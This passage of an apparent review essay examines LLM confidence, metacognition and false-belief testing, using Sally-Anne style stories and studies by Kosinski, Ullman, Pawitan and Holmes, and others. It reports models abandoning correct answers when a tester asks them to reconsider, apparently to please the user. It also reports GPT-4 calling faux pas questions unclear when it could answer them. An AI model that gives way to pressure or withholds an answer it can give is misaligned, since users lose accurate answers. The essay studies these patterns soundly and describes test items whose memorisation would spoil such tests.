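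Moran and Whiting then compared the models in pairs. If a model's stated confidence reflects its own ability, a model that predicts it can answer a question should do better on that question than a model that predicts it can't. They measured this with a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and averaged 0.04 on general-knowledge questions and 0.03 on olympiad mathematics. These small effects were statistically significant, but on every benchmark except one they disappeared in comparisons between models of similar accuracy. One model's confidence therefore predicted another model's success about as well as it predicted its own.

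The exception was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, where the average was 0.07. The signal came from pairs of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model. When asked whether they could solve a problem, reasoning models often solved it and based their answer on how that had gone. This can be a good way to produce a confidence report, but Moran and Whiting were looking for models' ability to judge whether they could solve a problem without attempting it.

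They also asked one or two representative models per benchmark the same confidence question 20 times at temperature 1, and compared how well the share of yes answers and the average confidence of all the models predicted whether the model would succeed. On the general-knowledge questions, Claude 3 Haiku's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.62 and GPT-4o's had 0.73, while the average had 0.75 for each. The average predicted success better in six of seven such comparisons and practically tied in the other. This is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it seems, because an average over 20 models smooths out each one's quirks and would be hard to beat even for a model with some self-knowledge, a problem the comparison of pairs doesn't have.

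The results matter for belief questions because some stories look harder than others. Stories with nested beliefs or many characters might reduce every model's confidence and accuracy. The AUROC would then be above 0.5 even if no model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones among equally complicated stories. Unlike the usual request for confidence, most of Moran and Whiting's questions came before the model had answered, so the model had less information to judge from than if it could see its answer.

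Ackerman (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*. The study uses games rather than asking models how confident they are. The games are modelled on experiments with animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a trial when unsure. The models date from early 2024 to August 2025.

In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question itself or passes it to a teammate, after seeing the teammate's record on 50 earlier questions. The team tries to get as many right answers as possible, so a model that can detect its own uncertainty should pass on the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as the topic, the length of the question and, where possible, the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. After that, the model's decisions were only weakly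 related to whether it had answered the question correctly in an earlier test. The highest partial correlation was 0.3, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The decisions were more strongly related to the uncertainty in the model's token probabilities, at almost 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever raised its team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone. It did so on two of the four question sets, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points.

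Ackerman compared these decisions with plain self-reports from the models that provide token probabilities. Compared with the decisions, stated confidence was generally more closely related to the visible signs of difficulty and less closely related to the token probabilities. Asking a model for a number may therefore underestimate how much information it can use.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model first answers a multiple-choice question. In a new session it sees the question again with its earlier answer blanked out, is told that the answer was wrong (which may or may not be true) and has to choose a different one. To do this reliably, it needs to work out what it would have answered. Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the model was told that its earlier answer had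 been lost in transmission. The score is the increase in changed answers over this neutral version, as a share of the largest increase possible.

Many models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. Ackerman also checked for strategies that don't involve anticipating the answer:

- A model that guesses at random should do no better than chance on questions it originally got wrong.
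- A model that looks for implausible options should not favour the option that it had ranked second.
- A model that makes its choices noisier should spread its probability more evenly over the options.

Of the 12 models whose probabilities allowed these checks, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini avoided all three explanations on both sets of questions.

Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from their controls. Ackerman removed a list of visible signs of difficulty but didn't test whether another model's uncertainty would have predicted the decisions equally well, so some of the correlation in the Delegate Game may come from different models finding the same questions hard. This explanation fits the Second Chance Game less well, because the model has to avoid one particular answer, though it could succeed by answering the question afresh and picking something else.

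Whether this counts as self-knowledge depends on the definition. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. The report must depend on internal states that nobody could recover from the input alone, and the model must have representations about its own representations, beyond those it uses to do the task. They point out that a model predicting its behaviour by simulating itself meets only the first condition. The same seems true of a model that plays the Second Chance Game by answering again. They also note that confidence can track accuracy without introspection, because the evidence that makes an answer likely to be right can also make the model confident. A story that clearly shows Sally was out of the room could raise both.

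I think that last point makes introspection less important for belief questions than it first appears. To find out whether a model infers Sally's belief, a tester needs to know whether the model's confidence depends on what Sally saw, and the model doesn't have to inspect itself for that.

### Keeping an answer when asked to reconsider

Pawitan and Holmes (2024) measured all three readings in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Mistral Large 2 at temperature 0. All three models date from 2024 and are now several generations old. The test had 187 questions about causes, 250 about whether an argument is valid, and 46 statistical puzzles.

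On the questions about arguments, GPT-4-turbo gave every answer a confidence score of 100, and the median token probability of its answers was above 99.5%, but its accuracy was between 60% and 70%. When Pawitan and Holmes prompted it with "Please think again carefully", it changed 98% of its wrong answers and 83% of its right ones. A model that starts with two-thirds of its answers right and switches at these rates will end up with 44% right, below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

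Pawitan and Holmes compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its handler. If a teacher already knows the answers and asks the model to think again only when it is wrong, the model will correct itself almost every time and appear to have information that the teacher supplied.

Answers that the models kept were still generally more accurate than answers they changed, and the models were more likely to keep answers with high token probabilities. In the GPT-4-turbo example, the model kept 17% of its right answers and 2% of its wrong ones. Using whether the model kept its answer as a two-level confidence score gives a type-2 AUROC of about 0.58, so it separates right answers from wrong ones only slightly.

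The wording of the request had a larger effect. These are the shares of first answers that each model kept on the questions about causes:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4-turbo | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please think again carefully" | 83% | 39% | 13% |
| The tester asks for a confidence score, then says that models always have to double-check | 98% | 65% | 98% |

It is hard to believe that Mistral seriously doubted 87% of its answers in the first case and 2% in the second. The questions were the same, but the cases differed in how strongly the conversation implied that the answer was wrong and in whether the model had already stated its confidence as a number.

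A model that changes its answer when challenged can be deferring to the tester. In ordinary conversation, people mostly ask someone to think again when they have noticed a mistake, so the request is evidence that the answer is wrong. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right, and people ask for a rethink ten times as often after wrong answers as after right ones. The request lowers the odds that the answer is right from 9:1 to 9:10, a probability of 47%. On a question with two options, it would then be reasonable to switch, even though nothing in the question had cast doubt on the first answer. Training that rewards models for pleasing users could produce the same behaviour without the model weighing evidence in this way. Either way, if a model changes "basket" to "box" when a tester asks whether it is sure, it may be responding to what the tester seems to think, and the change may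 reveal little about how the model understood Sally.

How often a model gives way also varies between versions. On the questions about arguments, GPT-4 from March 2023 changed 83% of its answers and GPT-4o changed 18%, although their accuracy was similar. With Mistral, however, the newer version gave way more often than the older one. This suggests that persistence depends partly on training choices that have little to do with how well the model reasons.

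Later experiments show that models can also stick to their answers too firmly. In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, models were told that an answer was wrong and should have changed it every time, but often they didn't. However, the earlier answer was hidden, so a model might have repeated it without recognising it. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Prasad and Nguyen in which models debated one another and grew more certain as the debate went on, until both sides reported confidence levels that were too high to both be right. But defending a position in a debate is different from reconsidering an answer at a user's request.

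Pawitan and Holmes also asked for fair betting odds on the questions about causes. Even odds imply a 50% chance of being right, and GPT-4o offered them 55% of the time. With a shorter version of the question, it offered them 81% of the time, but then kept 96% of its answers when asked to reconsider. Pawitan and Holmes think it probably misunderstood the betting question. If so, a tester who relied on bets alone would have badly underestimated its confidence.

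### A confidence test for belief questions

A study of confidence on belief questions would first need enough wrong answers, because a model that makes no errors has no type-2 AUROC. Between 16 and 34 of the 54 models that Hou and colleagues tested answered all 14 main false-belief items in CogBattery correctly, depending on how the items were presented. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.7 based on 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, has a margin of error of about 0.12 either way. That is nearly as large as the gap of 0.14 that Hou and colleagues found between models and people. A model with 95% accuracy would have to answer 400 questions to produce 20 errors. The study should therefore use new stories, including difficult ones, and ask reality and memory questions to identify errors that come from misreading the story.

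After each answer, the tester would ask for the probability that the answer is correct. The wording has to make clear that the question is about the model's confidence in its answer, not Sally's confidence about where her marble is. The tester would record token probabilities where they are available and repeat the whole run several times for reasoning models. The tester should ask the model to think again in a separate session, because Pawitan and Holmes found that models change their answers less often after giving a confidence score. This request should follow both right and wrong answers, and the tester should try more than one wording.

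The analysis would compare stories of the same type, so that models get no credit just for being less confident on second-order questions, which are hard. It would also test whether a model's confidence predicts its own errors better than another model's confidence does. Human confidence ratings would show what counts as a good score on this material. Some may already exist, because Hou and colleagues list dropping confidence ratings among their changes to an earlier experiment on nested beliefs, which implies that the human participants in that experiment gave ratings.

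To separate inference from pattern matching, the tester could independently vary how closely a story resembles the well-known false-belief tasks and how clearly it establishes what the character saw. For example, Sally might be in another town when Anne moves the marble, or in the doorway, where she may or may not have noticed. If a model infers beliefs, its confidence should fall when Sally is in the doorway and stay about the same when a story is unfamiliar but equally clear. If it matches patterns, its confidence should depend on the resemblance and stay high when Sally is in the doorway, as long as the rest of the story looks like the classic one.

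## The model's confidence and the confidence of the person described

When a character sees only part of what happens, questions about confidence become ambiguous. "How certain is it that the marble is in the box?" could mean how likely the marble is to be there, how sure Sally is that it's there, or how sure the model is about what Sally believes. A correct answer to one of these questions can look wrong when it is read as an answer to another.

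### Sally behind fogged glass

Suppose Sally puts her marble in the basket and steps out onto the porch. Through the fogged glass of the door, she can dimly see Anne bending over the containers. The narrator states that Anne moves the marble to the box. The model now has to judge how much Sally saw, and it considers three possibilities:

| What Sally saw | Chance, in the model's view | Sally's confidence that the marble is in the box |
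|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 20% | 0% |
| Anne's arm going from basket to box | 50% | 60% |
| The marble itself | 30% | 100% |

Three different numbers follow, and they are compatible:

- **The fact:** the marble is in the box with a probability of 100%, because the narrator says so.
- **Sally's confidence:** the model's best estimate is that she is 60% sure it is in the box (0.2 × 0% + 0.5 × 60% + 0.3 × 100%).
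- **The model's confidence about Sally:** the model is 80% sure that she thinks the box is more likely than the basket, since this is true if she saw either the arm or the marble.

If Sally looks first in the more likely place, a well-calibrated model should also give "box" a token probability of 80% as the place she will look first.

Suppose a tester asks where Sally thinks the marble is and how sure that is, and the model replies "the box, 60%". The model means that Sally is 60% sure, which is correct, but the tester takes 60% as the model's confidence in its answer. If 80% of the model's answers about such stories are right, the tester will wrongly conclude that the model is underconfident by 20 points. This problem is hard to notice in the standard story because the two confidences are nearly the same: Sally is certain that the marble is in the basket, and the model can be nearly certain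 that she thinks so.

Models may also judge another agent's knowledge better than their own. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) tested models in a game with a teammate. Without intermediate reasoning, models correctly answered 95.0% of questions about the teammate's knowledge and 99.7% of questions about the content of the teammate's false belief, but only 61.5% of questions about their own knowledge.

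### When the fact affects the estimate of someone's confidence

A model given the marble's location may overestimate how sure Sally is of where it is. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, found this kind of error in an experiment with ten models. They used 14 expressions of uncertainty in sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable the statement was from the speaker's perspective, on a scale from 0 to 100.

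Some of the statements could not be checked, such as that the speaker's boss has two pets. Belem and colleagues also gave these statements to 94 people, and scored each answer by the share of people's answers that matched it. Seven of the ten models agreed with the common human reading significantly more closely than individual people did on average.

The models did worse when the statements were true or false trivia. Their agreement score fell by 4.3 points on average, compared with 0.9 for people. The six best models estimated the speaker's confidence to be 7.0 points lower on average when the statement was false, even though the speakers used the same expressions. The difference depended on the expression and reached 49.5 points for "possible". On another 400 statements from school science questions, nine of the ten models showed a significant difference, ranging from about 6 to 17 points.

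Some adjustment for whether a statement is true may be reasonable. People are generally surer of true things than of false ones, so a statement's truth is weak evidence of how sure the speaker is, and this evidence is more useful when she uses a vague word like "possible". But the human participants could have used the same evidence, and they adjusted much less. The models were still mostly answering about the speaker, since a model that only gave its own view would have put true statements near 100 and false ones near 0. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may have changed.

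### Confidence that people don't put into words

In ordinary conversation, people often don't say how sure they are. In *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, Sicilia and Alikhani (2025) tested whether eight models could estimate how sure a person was in negotiations over camping supplies, video calls between strangers, and conversations about booking hotels and restaurants. For a video call, the model had to estimate how certain one person was that they liked the other "more than would occur by chance". The researchers converted the person's private rating after the call into a probability and compared the model's estimate with it.

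They measured success by the share of variance explained:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model's estimates) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 100%, and one that only matches the average guess scores 0%. The models' unadjusted estimates scored −370%, so their squared error was 4.7 times that of the average guess. After Sicilia and Alikhani fitted a linear correction to 100 examples, the score rose to 1.5%. The paper's headline figure, "up to 7%", is GPT-4o's corrected score on the booking conversations. On the video calls, the models averaged 0.5% after correction, and people scored only 2.7%.

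These low scores are partly due to what the researchers measured. Someone who rates her liking for another person at 4 out of 7 may be completely sure that she likes him moderately, so the rating measures the strength of a feeling more than confidence in a belief. In the booking conversations, outside readers rated how satisfied the customer was, so GPT-4o's 7% reflects how well it predicted these readers' impressions.

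Sicilia and Alikhani also define "false uncertainty" as a person's confidence minus the actual probability. In the fogged-glass story, Sally's false uncertainty about the box is 60% − 100%, or −40 points. For the video calls, the models estimated how confident one person was that the other liked them, and how likely it was that the other did. The two estimates were usually close, while the real differences varied widely. The models may have failed to separate the person's view from the fact. But a polite conversation may contain few signs that someone is misjudging the other person, which would make a small difference a sensible guess.

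### Reluctance to commit

A model can also judge correctly what a character probably knew and still decline to say so. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) reports this for stories about a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the right answer is no.

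GPT-4, which the researchers tested in 2023, scored well below people on these stories, and GPT-3.5 did worse still. But the models rarely claimed that the speaker knew, which happened in only two of 349 responses. Most of their errors were answers to the effect that the story didn't give enough information. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations:

- The models fail to infer what the speaker knew.
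- They come up with the right explanation but can't rank it above the alternatives.
- They recognise the right explanation as the likeliest but are too cautious to commit to it.

To decide between these explanations, the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know. GPT-4 chose "didn't know" every time, across 15 stories in 15 separate sessions. This supports the third explanation. Suppose GPT-4 puts an 85% probability on Lisa not knowing, but only gives a definite "no" when it is at least 95% sure. It will say the answer to the original question is unclear, but it can still answer the new one, which only requires a probability above 50%.

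However, "didn't know" was the right answer to every story, so a model that always assumes ignorance would score perfectly. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote three versions of each of six new stories. The speaker's remark suggested that they didn't know, gave no hint either way, or suggested that they knew. GPT-4's answers shifted in the right direction for both versions with a hint. LLaMA2-70B, which had outscored people on the original test, answered much the same whether the remark gave no hint or suggested knowledge. Its earlier success may have come from a bias towards assuming ignorance.

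The new stories also show how often GPT-4 and the human participants said they were unsure:

| | Remark suggests ignorance | No hint | Remark suggests knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6 of 90 (7%) | 42 of 90 (47%) | 17 of 90 (19%) |
| People | 11 of 303 (4%) | 28 of 303 (9%) | 0 of 298 (0%) |

GPT-4 was more cautious than people in all three versions. But where the story gave no hint, "unsure" is arguably the best answer, and most people didn't choose it. GPT-4's caution about Lisa is also defensible if the question is read literally, because the story doesn't rule out that she knew and was being rude.

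The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 could make the inference, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 had already made it when it called the original question unclear. Asking which possibility is more likely may have prompted GPT-4 to work this out for the first time. Strachan and colleagues themselves suggest that GPT models don't make such inferences spontaneously to reduce uncertainty. The comparison also doesn't measure how sure GPT-4 was, since it would give the same answer whether it was 51% or 99% confident.

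### Confirming what a user believes

A model can answer questions about first-person beliefs incorrectly even when there is nothing to infer. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur et al., 2024) introduced KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions about knowledge and belief. One task has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true. GPT-4o's accuracy was 98.2% when X was true and 64.4% when it was false.

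A later version of the study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, covers 24 models. According to a Nature Asia press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models from GPT-4o onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely. When the belief belonged to someone else ("Mary believes that..."), accuracy fell by 15.5% in the older models but by only 1.6% in the newer ones. The newer models therefore had little trouble attributing a false belief to someone else, but they tended to correct a user's false belief instead of acknowledging that the user held it.

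*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) tested this explanation on ten open-weight models, including the recent Qwen 3.5 family, by replacing "believe" with 17 other expressions. With "believe", accuracy was 28 points higher for true claims than for false ones. The gap was 50 points with "vaguely remember", but with "seriously doubt" accuracy was 14 points lower for true claims.

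The user's stated confidence also affected the models' accuracy. When the user claimed to be 0% to 80% confident, the five largest models were right at least 73% of the time, and usually more than 90%, on both true and false claims. At 100% confidence, their accuracy on false claims dropped by 18% to 48%, depending on the model, while their accuracy on true claims barely changed. A tester who used only completely confident characters might therefore underestimate how well these models keep track of beliefs.

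To test whether fact-checking was the cause, Nguyen and Salim added one of three instructions to the prompt. These are the average accuracies on false claims for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain":

| Instruction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3% |
| The model must check the facts first | 37.2% |
| The model may or may not check the facts | 56.8% |
| The model's job is not fact-checking | 80.7% |

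All three instructions mention "the user's stated belief", so this reminder alone can't explain most of the improvement in the last row. The models could mostly do the task but often answered a different question. The mistake is understandable, because people rarely ask others what they themselves believe, and "Do I believe that X?" can sound like a request to check X.

Newer models were not consistently better without the instruction not to fact-check. Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, confirmed 93% of false beliefs, while the newer Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B confirmed 33%. With the instruction, they confirmed 100% and 96%, respectively. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed frontier models, which may behave differently.

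One weakness of the task is that the right answer is always yes. Nguyen and Salim changed the order of the options and found that the models weren't simply choosing the first one, but this doesn't rule out a general tendency to say yes. They suggest adding questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", which would help test for this.

### How to word a confidence question

A confidence question should make clear whose confidence it is about and what that confidence is in. For the fogged-glass story, the tester could ask:

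- How likely is it that the marble is in the box?
- How likely does Sally think it is that the marble is in the box?
- Which container does Sally think is more likely to hold the marble, and how likely is it that your answer to this question is correct?

The last question is about which container Sally favours, so the model doesn't need a "can't tell" option and can express its doubt in the number. The tester can therefore measure the model's judgement separately from how readily it commits to an answer, which "Did Lisa know?" doesn't allow. The story is in the third person, so there is also no user belief for the model to correct. The tester should ask the three questions in separate sessions so that the model can't copy a number from one answer to the next.

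Even clear wording doesn't guarantee that the model answers the intended question, as the trivia experiment shows. The tester can check this by changing the story so that only one of the three numbers should change:

| Story | Marble is in the box | Sally's confidence that it is | Model's confidence that she favours the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogged glass | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Sally later tells a friend, sincerely, that she is 60% sure it is in the box | 100% | 60% | Nearly 100% |
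| Anne later moves the marble back, and Sally has no idea | 0% | 60% | 80% |

If the model's estimate of Sally's confidence falls when Anne moves the marble back, the marble's actual location is influencing the estimate. If the estimate rises towards 100% when Sally tells her friend that she is 60% sure, the model is probably reporting its own confidence instead of hers.

The 60% and 80% in the original story depend on invented probabilities about what Sally saw, so a tester can't mark a model wrong for answering 50% and 70%. But the tester can check whether the number that should change does, and in the right direction. The tester could also give people the same stories and compare their estimates with the model's.

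An average can still be misleading. Suppose the door has a blind instead of fogged glass, and there is a 60% chance that it was up. Sally then either saw everything or saw nothing, so she is certain of one container or the other. The model's best single estimate of her confidence in the box is still 60%, although she can't be 60% sure. To distinguish this case from one in which Sally is 60% sure, the tester has to ask the model how likely each level of her confidence is.

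## Changes of wording that should leave the answer alone, and changes that should not

If a tester edits the story so that Anne moves the marble back to the basket while Sally is out of sight, Sally's confidence about where it is should not change. Testers can make the same kind of edit when they ask for a plain answer instead of a number.

Invariance means giving the same answer when a change to the story or wording doesn't affect what is true of the character's belief. Its counterpart is sensitivity to relevant change, which means giving a different answer when the character learns something that matters. (This is unrelated to confidence sensitivity.) Here is one altered story of each kind:

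- Sally puts her marble in the basket and goes out. It starts to rain. Anne moves the marble to the box, and Sally comes back with wet hair.
- Sally puts her marble in the basket and goes out. Anne moves the marble to the box and calls through the window to tell her. Sally hears this, believes it and comes back.

Sally will look in the basket in the first story and in the box in the second, where she learns where the marble is. A model that always names the original location says "basket" both times, so it gets only the first story right. If a tester used only irrelevant changes, this model would seem perfectly robust. Counting right answers over both stories would give it 50%, the same as a model that guesses at random between the two places. To tell these models apart, the tester has to look at which stories each one gets wrong.

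### Sixteen answers to one task

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, built both requirements into the scoring. The study used 40 new tasks, 20 with mislabelled containers and 20 with moved objects. Each task has a false-belief story and three true-belief controls, which are nearly identical stories in which the character isn't mistaken. In one task, John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box:

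| Story | Where the cat is | Where John will look | Is "the original location" right for John? |
|---|---|---|---|
| John is away when Mark moves the cat | box | basket | Yes |
| John is there when Mark moves the cat | box | box | No |
| John is away, but Mark phones and tells him | box | box | No |
| John is away, and Mark puts the cat back in the basket | basket | basket | Yes |

Each story also has a reversed version in which the two containers swap roles, which catches a model that favours the word "basket". This brings each task to eight stories. For each story, the model completes one sentence about the facts and one about the character's belief, so a task has 16 prompts and the whole set has 640. A model solves a task only if it gets all 16 right.

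Suppose a model always gets the facts right but names the original location for every belief. It answers 12 of 16 prompts correctly, eight about facts and four about beliefs. A model that always names what the label says gets the same score on the mislabelled containers. Together, these two rules would answer 480 of the 640 prompts correctly but solve none of the 40 tasks.

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, including 90% of those with mislabelled containers and 60% of those with moved objects. GPT-3-davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo solved 20%, and the smaller and older models solved none. Kosinski compares GPT-4's score with six-year-olds' scores, but notes that studies of people usually use less strict scoring.

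The study also fed GPT-4 one story sentence by sentence. After "Here is a bag filled with popcorn", GPT-4 predicted that Sam would tell a friend she had found a bag of popcorn. The prediction switched to chocolate as the story revealed that the bag was labelled "chocolate" and then that Sam didn't look inside. GPT-4 predicted throughout that Sam would find popcorn if she opened the bag. The added sentences therefore changed the predicted belief but not the predicted contents, as they should.

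### What all-correct scoring rewards

If a model gets each prompt right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it solves a 16-prompt task with probability p¹⁶. A model that is right on 95% of prompts therefore solves only 44% of tasks:

| Accuracy on each prompt | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0015% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 95% | 44% |
| 98% | 72% |
| 99% | 85% |

On the same assumption, GPT-4's 75% corresponds to about 98% accuracy per prompt, and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo's 20% to about 90%. All-correct scoring makes lucky passes very rare, but it also magnifies small differences in reliability, so an 8-point gap between the models would appear as a 55-point gap in the headline score.

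Real errors are rarely independent. A model that is right on 95% of the 640 prompts makes 32 errors. If those errors cover every prompt in two tasks, the model solves 38 of the 40 tasks, or 95%, but if they fall in 32 different tasks, it solves only eight, or 20%. A report of the number of solved tasks should therefore include a breakdown by type of story, because a model with a few scattered errors can score as badly as one that ignores what John knows.

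GPT-3-davinci-003 solved 90% of Kosinski's original tasks. Its score fell to 60% when he revised the stories after reviewers' comments, and to 20% when he added true-belief controls. He takes the last drop as a sign that superficial patterns had helped the model with the false-belief stories. But if a task without controls had four prompts, two for the false-belief story and two for its reversal, a score of 60% corresponds to 88% accuracy per prompt. A model with that accuracy would solve only 13% of the tasks with controls, which have 16 prompts. The longer test could therefore explain the whole drop even if the controls were no harder than the original stories.

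A model can also pass a task that it answers inconsistently. In one control, Sam looks inside the bag before reading the label. GPT-4 completed the sentence about her belief correctly, with "popcorn", in 88.5% of 1,000 runs at temperature 1 and with "chocolate" in the rest. Kosinski scored the tasks at temperature 0, where the model gives its most likely answer, so the errors at temperature 1 may not lower its score.

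### Ullman's eight alterations

The first version of Kosinski's study appeared in early 2023, without the controls. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, responded by altering two of its stories. He tested GPT-3.5, the model that Kosinski lists as GPT-3-davinci-003, and read off its probabilities. In the original stories, it correctly expected Sam to believe the chocolate label and John to look in the basket. These are the probabilities it gave to the same answers after each alteration, when the prompt asked what the character believes or thinks:

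| Alteration | Probability of the old answer |
|---|---|
| The popcorn bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag holds popcorn, and she believes it | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks around the room | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he is going to move the cat, and John believes him | 97% |
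| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

The old answer is wrong or unsupported in every row. Each change is relevant because it alters what the character in question knows or can learn from the label, although Ullman concludes that the model is sensitive to small, irrelevant changes. GPT-3.5 failed because it did not change its answer. By contrast, the right answer stays the same with Verma and colleagues' label, which the observer couldn't read.

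Ullman found one truly irrelevant change by accident. In an earlier draft, the transparent-bag story had two spaces instead of one before "Sam finds the bag". With one space, GPT-3.5 completed "She loves eating" with "popcorn" at 58%. With two, "chocolate" was more likely, at 53%. The extra space changed an answer that was already close. On the belief prompt, GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% in the corrected version.

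Some of the altered stories are less clear than they appear in the table. The one with the phone call still ends with the statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which seems to conflict with the call. The story with transparent containers is clearer, since Ullman reports that the errors persisted even when John looked carefully around the room.

Kosinski objects that eight examples built from two of the 40 tasks don't show how often the model fails. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, applied Ullman's alterations more systematically to Kosinski's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long since replaced by newer models, each got only 18.8% of the transparent-container items right. GPT-4's failure is more striking because it had done so well on the unaltered stories.

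### Seeing a thing and knowing what it is

Kosinski also replied that a model might fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't understand transparency. A model could have that gap in its physical knowledge and still have a good grasp of beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this by spelling out one missing step at a time.

In their stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream with a "jam" label, reads the label and is delighted. The model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The researchers ran 14 stories 20 times each at temperature 1, in several versions:

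| What the story adds or changes | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the container is "transparent") | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| Anna looks at the container after reading the label | 37% | 40% |
| Anna looks at the container and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a score of around 20% means the models were reliably choosing the label. Explaining transparency didn't help, which counts against Kosinski's reply, at least for these models. GPT-4's score doubled when the story mentioned that Anna looks, but it stayed below chance. The large improvement came only when the story stated that she recognises the contents.

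Keller and Eisenmann think these results show a weakness in the models' picture of the world, because a model that learns only from text has never seen a transparent bag. But GPT-4 needed help inferring what Anna knows from what she sees. Pi and colleagues consider this step arguably a crucial part of theory of mind, and it is also central to inferring beliefs. If the tester supplies it by stating that Anna recognises the ice cream, the model only has to connect that knowledge with her delight.

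The 90% score is still informative because the misleading label remained in the story, so a model that always followed the label would have kept answering "jam". Pi and colleagues also checked whether the extra words alone could explain the improvement. GPT-4 scored 27% when Anna recognised what the label said instead of what was inside, and 56% when the story said she "visualizes" the contents. The added length and the mention of her mind may therefore explain some of the gain, but the information about what she recognised mattered most. The researchers added these two checks after seeing the first results, and ran them only on GPT-4.

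People did relatively badly on the transparent version in the study by Strachan and colleagues. A change that looks trivial to its author may not be trivial to readers, so a fair test needs human answers to both the original and the altered stories.

### "Thinks" and "looks"

Ullman's transfer stories suggest that GPT-3.5's answers may also be unstable when the verb in the prompt changes. When the cat was on the containers, the model gave the old location a probability of 97% if the prompt began "John thinks" but 74% if it began "John will look". For Mark, the figures were 99% and 54%. The verb doesn't change what John or Mark believes, so the answer should not depend on it.

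Two studies from 2026 examine this with Trott and colleagues' 192 passages. Half of the passages end by mentioning a belief, and the other half end by mentioning only an action. The character sees the move in half of the passages, so a model that always names the original location scores 50%. The passages also vary in which location they mention first and which they mention last, so a model can't score well by always naming the first or always naming the last.

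Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, compared the probabilities that 41 open-weight models gave to the two locations. Only 14 showed a statistically reliable difference between passages where the character saw the move and passages where he didn't. The best models chose the right location in 74.5% of the passages, and the average across models was 56.4%. The 613 human participants, who each read one passage, were right 82.7% of the time. The models' accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters.

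A model can be statistically sensitive to a change in the story and still answer wrongly. For example, it might give the original location a probability of 90% when John is away during the move and 70% when he watches it. The probability falls, as it should, but the model still names the wrong place in the second story.

Both models and people were more likely to choose the original location when the verb was "thinks", whether or not the character had seen the move. The verb's effect on people was about as large as its average effect on the models, but what the character had seen affected people much more than it affected any model. Trott and colleagues suggest that "John thinks the book is in the box" weakly implies that it isn't there, since a speaker who agreed with John would more naturally say "knows". Readers can learn this association from ordinary language. People's answers also change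 somewhat with wording, so a small effect of wording can't by itself rule out inference about beliefs.

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, ran the same passages on 17 open-weight models and broke the results down by verb and by what the character had seen. The pattern is clearest in OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, which the researchers searched to confirm that it didn't contain the test stories. These are the accuracies at the end of the main phase of training, before the models learned to follow instructions:

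| Model size (billions of parameters) | Away, "goes to get" | Away, "thinks" | Watching, "goes to get" | Watching, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% | 77% | 75% |
| 7 | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13 | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32 | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model got 45 of 48 passages right when the character was away and 9 of 48 when he watched, so it behaved much like the rule that always names the original location. A tester who used only false-belief stories with "thinks" would have measured 94% accuracy and judged the model excellent. With "goes to get", the 7-billion-parameter model did nearly the opposite, almost always naming the object's actual location.

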